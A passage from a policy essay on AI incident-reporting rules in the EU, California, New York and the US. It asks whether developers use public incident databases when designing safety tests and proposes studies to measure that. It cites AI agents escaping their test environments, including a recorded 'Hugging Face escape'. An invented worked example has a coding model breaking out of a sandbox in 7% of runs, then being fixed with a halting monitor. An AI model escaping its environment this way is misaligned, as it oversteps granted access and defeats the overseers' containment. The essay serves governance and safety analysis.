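The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests using "public incident reports" among other evidence to judge how likely and how serious a system's effects are. California's SB 53 could indirectly make this advice binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards, and the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to consult public incident reports before each release would then have to do it, but it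 could avoid the obligation by not making the promise.

| Rule | Report own incidents? | Read about others' incidents? | What the regulator shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Signatories must consider those involving similar models | No fixed schedule |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, usually within 15 days | No | An anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027 |
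| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, within 72 hours | No | Annual reports from a new state office |
| US risk management framework | Recommended | Recommended | Nothing |

Congress was considering three major proposals in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could ask a team what it had changed after a competitor's incident, much as nuclear inspectors do, but that would depend on how the regulator used its powers.

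California's Office of Emergency Services will be the first of these regulators required to share incident information. From 1 January 2027, it must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report probably won't help anyone design a test, because the office will have to leave out much of the detail about the task, the tools and the sequence of events. There are so few large developers that these details could easily identify the company.

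The AI Office has no deadline for sharing what it learns, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send it. But Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If it circulated a two-page warning about a new kind of escape, with the company's name removed, every signatory would have to consider it when next listing a model's risks. Uuk reports that the AI Office has already discussed incidents with its advisers, as part of a review of technological developments it presented to the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026.

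### One model, from record to release

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a coding model in spring 2027. The company and the figures below are invented, but the incident, the Hugging Face escape, is in the OECD's database.

An analyst on the safety team searches the database for cyberattacks by AI agents and finds the entry. Measure 3.1 didn't require this search. The company could have complied by relying on a literature review and a panel of security experts, if these were appropriate for the risk. The experts would almost certainly have mentioned such a famous incident, but they might not have known about an obscure one.

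She then has to decide whether the incident involved a similar model. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, so she knows little about its capabilities, and a colleague could argue in good faith that it was too different to count. Even if the model is similar enough, the company only has to take the incident into account. The Code already puts loss of control on the company's list, and the record adds a scenario in which a model breaks out of a test because it can't otherwise finish its task.

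The analyst proposes a test that gives the model a hacking exercise it can't solve, in a sealed environment with one deliberate weakness. Outside that environment is a simulated company with a customer database. The model breaks out in 14 of the team's 200 runs, or 7%. The team could instead have decided that its existing tests already covered escapes, because Measure 3.2 requires the information to influence the design of the tests but doesn't require a separate test for each incident.

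Next, managers have to decide whether 7% is acceptable. The company has a lot of freedom here because it writes its own criteria. Under the Code, the company's risk levels must be based on what a model can do, and may also reflect what it tends to do. Breaking out when asked only to solve a puzzle is a tendency. If the company's levels depend only on capabilities, and the model is no better at hacking than its predecessor, the result might not move it to a higher level. The managers would still have to consider the result, but they could release the model as planned.

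Suppose instead that they judge the risk unacceptable. Measure 4.2 then bars them from proceeding until they fix the problem. The company trains the model to report that a task is impossible, adds a monitor that halts any run in which the model leaves its environment, and repeats the test that the incident record prompted. The model now leaves its environment in 2 of 200 runs. The managers release it three weeks late, with network access off by default.

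The company describes the test in its report to the AI Office and includes at least five randomly chosen transcripts. It doesn't have to mention the database entry that gave the analyst the idea. If the team had rejected the entry instead, the company wouldn't have to list it or explain why they rejected it. The AI Office could still find out by asking, since Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keeping track of key decisions in their risk assessments.

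### Should the duty be stronger?

A stronger rule could require signatories to search at least two named databases before each major release for incidents that involve similar models or any of the four specified risks. Signatories would record their search terms and, for the closest matches, explain what they changed or why they changed nothing. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it could propose this rule by summer 2027.

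Consulting incident records would take little time. If software narrowed the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,600 incidents to 40, and an engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would take 20 hours. The Code already suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations.

The rule would also give the AI Office something to check. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and others complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. A written record of a search is easy to verify because an official can repeat the search. If the company's list omits a relevant incident that the official knows of, the official can also ask why.

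There are also good arguments against requiring a fixed search. The databases contain little about biological weapons, and a company would probably learn more by spending an extra 20 hours talking to virologists. The Code's flexible wording lets developers choose the best source for each risk. A fixed search could also become a formality, as it did for the NASA manager who was glad to have checked the box. The AI Office has 36 people in its evaluation unit, so it might not read the explanations closely enough to prevent this.

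Companies that dislike the new text might also leave the Code, since signing is voluntary. But one small search is unlikely to drive anyone away, because the Code already requires outside testing and detailed reports on every major model. Fear of lawsuits is a more serious concern. Sending the list to the AI Office in confidence would reduce this risk, though a court might still order the company to hand it over.

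A narrow version of the duty seems worth trying for loss of control and cyberattacks, where the recent records are detailed and relevant. There is much less reason to require it for biological weapons until the records improve. The AI Office could ask each signatory now, without waiting for a new Code, which incidents it considered before its last release, and assess the quality of the answers.

### Have assessments changed since the Code?

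The public evidence is mostly indirect, and no developer appears to have published a case in which the Code led it to consult an incident database and then change a test.

OpenAI's analysis of past cyberattacks is the kind of work that Measure 3.1 describes, and it appeared in a system card after the Code was published. But OpenAI doesn't credit the Code, and its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention incident databases. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts for escapes is a much clearer case of one company's incident changing another's practice, but Anthropic attributes the search to OpenAI's announcement.

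CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office showed how data on a model's use after release could contribute to risk assessments. Such data concern a company's own products, which developers already have the strongest reasons to study.

The AI Office may hold better evidence. Signatories send it their full model reports but publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The replies to the Commission's questions about changed practices could be even more useful. Outsiders would know far more if the AI Office published even a count of how many model reports mention an outside incident, and how many of those describe a resulting test.

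Even a high count wouldn't prove that the Code had caused the change, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stated in April 2025, three months before the Code came out, that they used incident reports to identify risks. A fair comparison requires knowing what companies were doing before the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could be a starting point because it compares leading companies' commitments and practices with the Code's third draft.

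Researchers could repeat that comparison to see whether signatories changed more than companies that didn't sign. But there are only a few frontier developers, and those that signed may have been more careful to begin with. The escapes of summer 2026 also alarmed all the developers at once, whether or not they had signed.

### Studies that could settle the matter

The simplest useful study would compare test plans from before and after consultation. A team writes down the risks it has identified and the tests it intends to run, then gives the plan to someone who will keep it unchanged. The team spends a day reading relevant incident records and writes a second version. Reviewers then judge which version is better without knowing which came first.

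People usually improve a plan when they look at it again, so some teams should spend the same day rethinking theirs without records. The difference between the two groups' improvements would be the effect of the records. If both groups add about four tests, the records probably contributed little. The study should also run the new tests, because one that finds a failure the original plan would have missed is more useful than ten that find nothing.

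A larger experiment could assign teams at random to receive matched incidents, which would show whether the records help under normal working conditions. Its main problem is the number of teams it would need. If 15% of teams would add an important test anyway, and incident records raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No frontier developer makes 240 major releases in a few years, though a large company might have that many teams building products on its models.

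A single developer could avoid this problem by randomising the incidents instead of the teams. Researchers would pick, say, 240 recorded failures that the developer's current tests don't cover, and send a random half to the staff who design tests. Six months later, they would check how many failures in each half the tests now cover. If the tests covered 30% of the failures that staff received and 15% of the others, sending the records would have substantially increased coverage.

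A test inspired by one incident of a deleted database would probably cover several similar incidents, including some that the researchers had withheld. They would therefore need to group similar failures and assign whole groups at random, which means finding more incidents to get an equally reliable answer. Staff would also hear about some of the withheld incidents in the news. That is a strength of the design, since the question is what an incident database adds to what developers would have learned anyway.

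The company shouldn't withhold anything that could prevent serious harm, so the researchers would have to send the most serious incidents to everyone and leave them out of the comparison. They would then learn most about common failures such as deleted files, and very little about the rare disasters that the Code is mainly meant to prevent. The best available evidence on those disasters would be detailed accounts of individual cases, in which a developer publishes the record it found, the test it added and the decision that followed.
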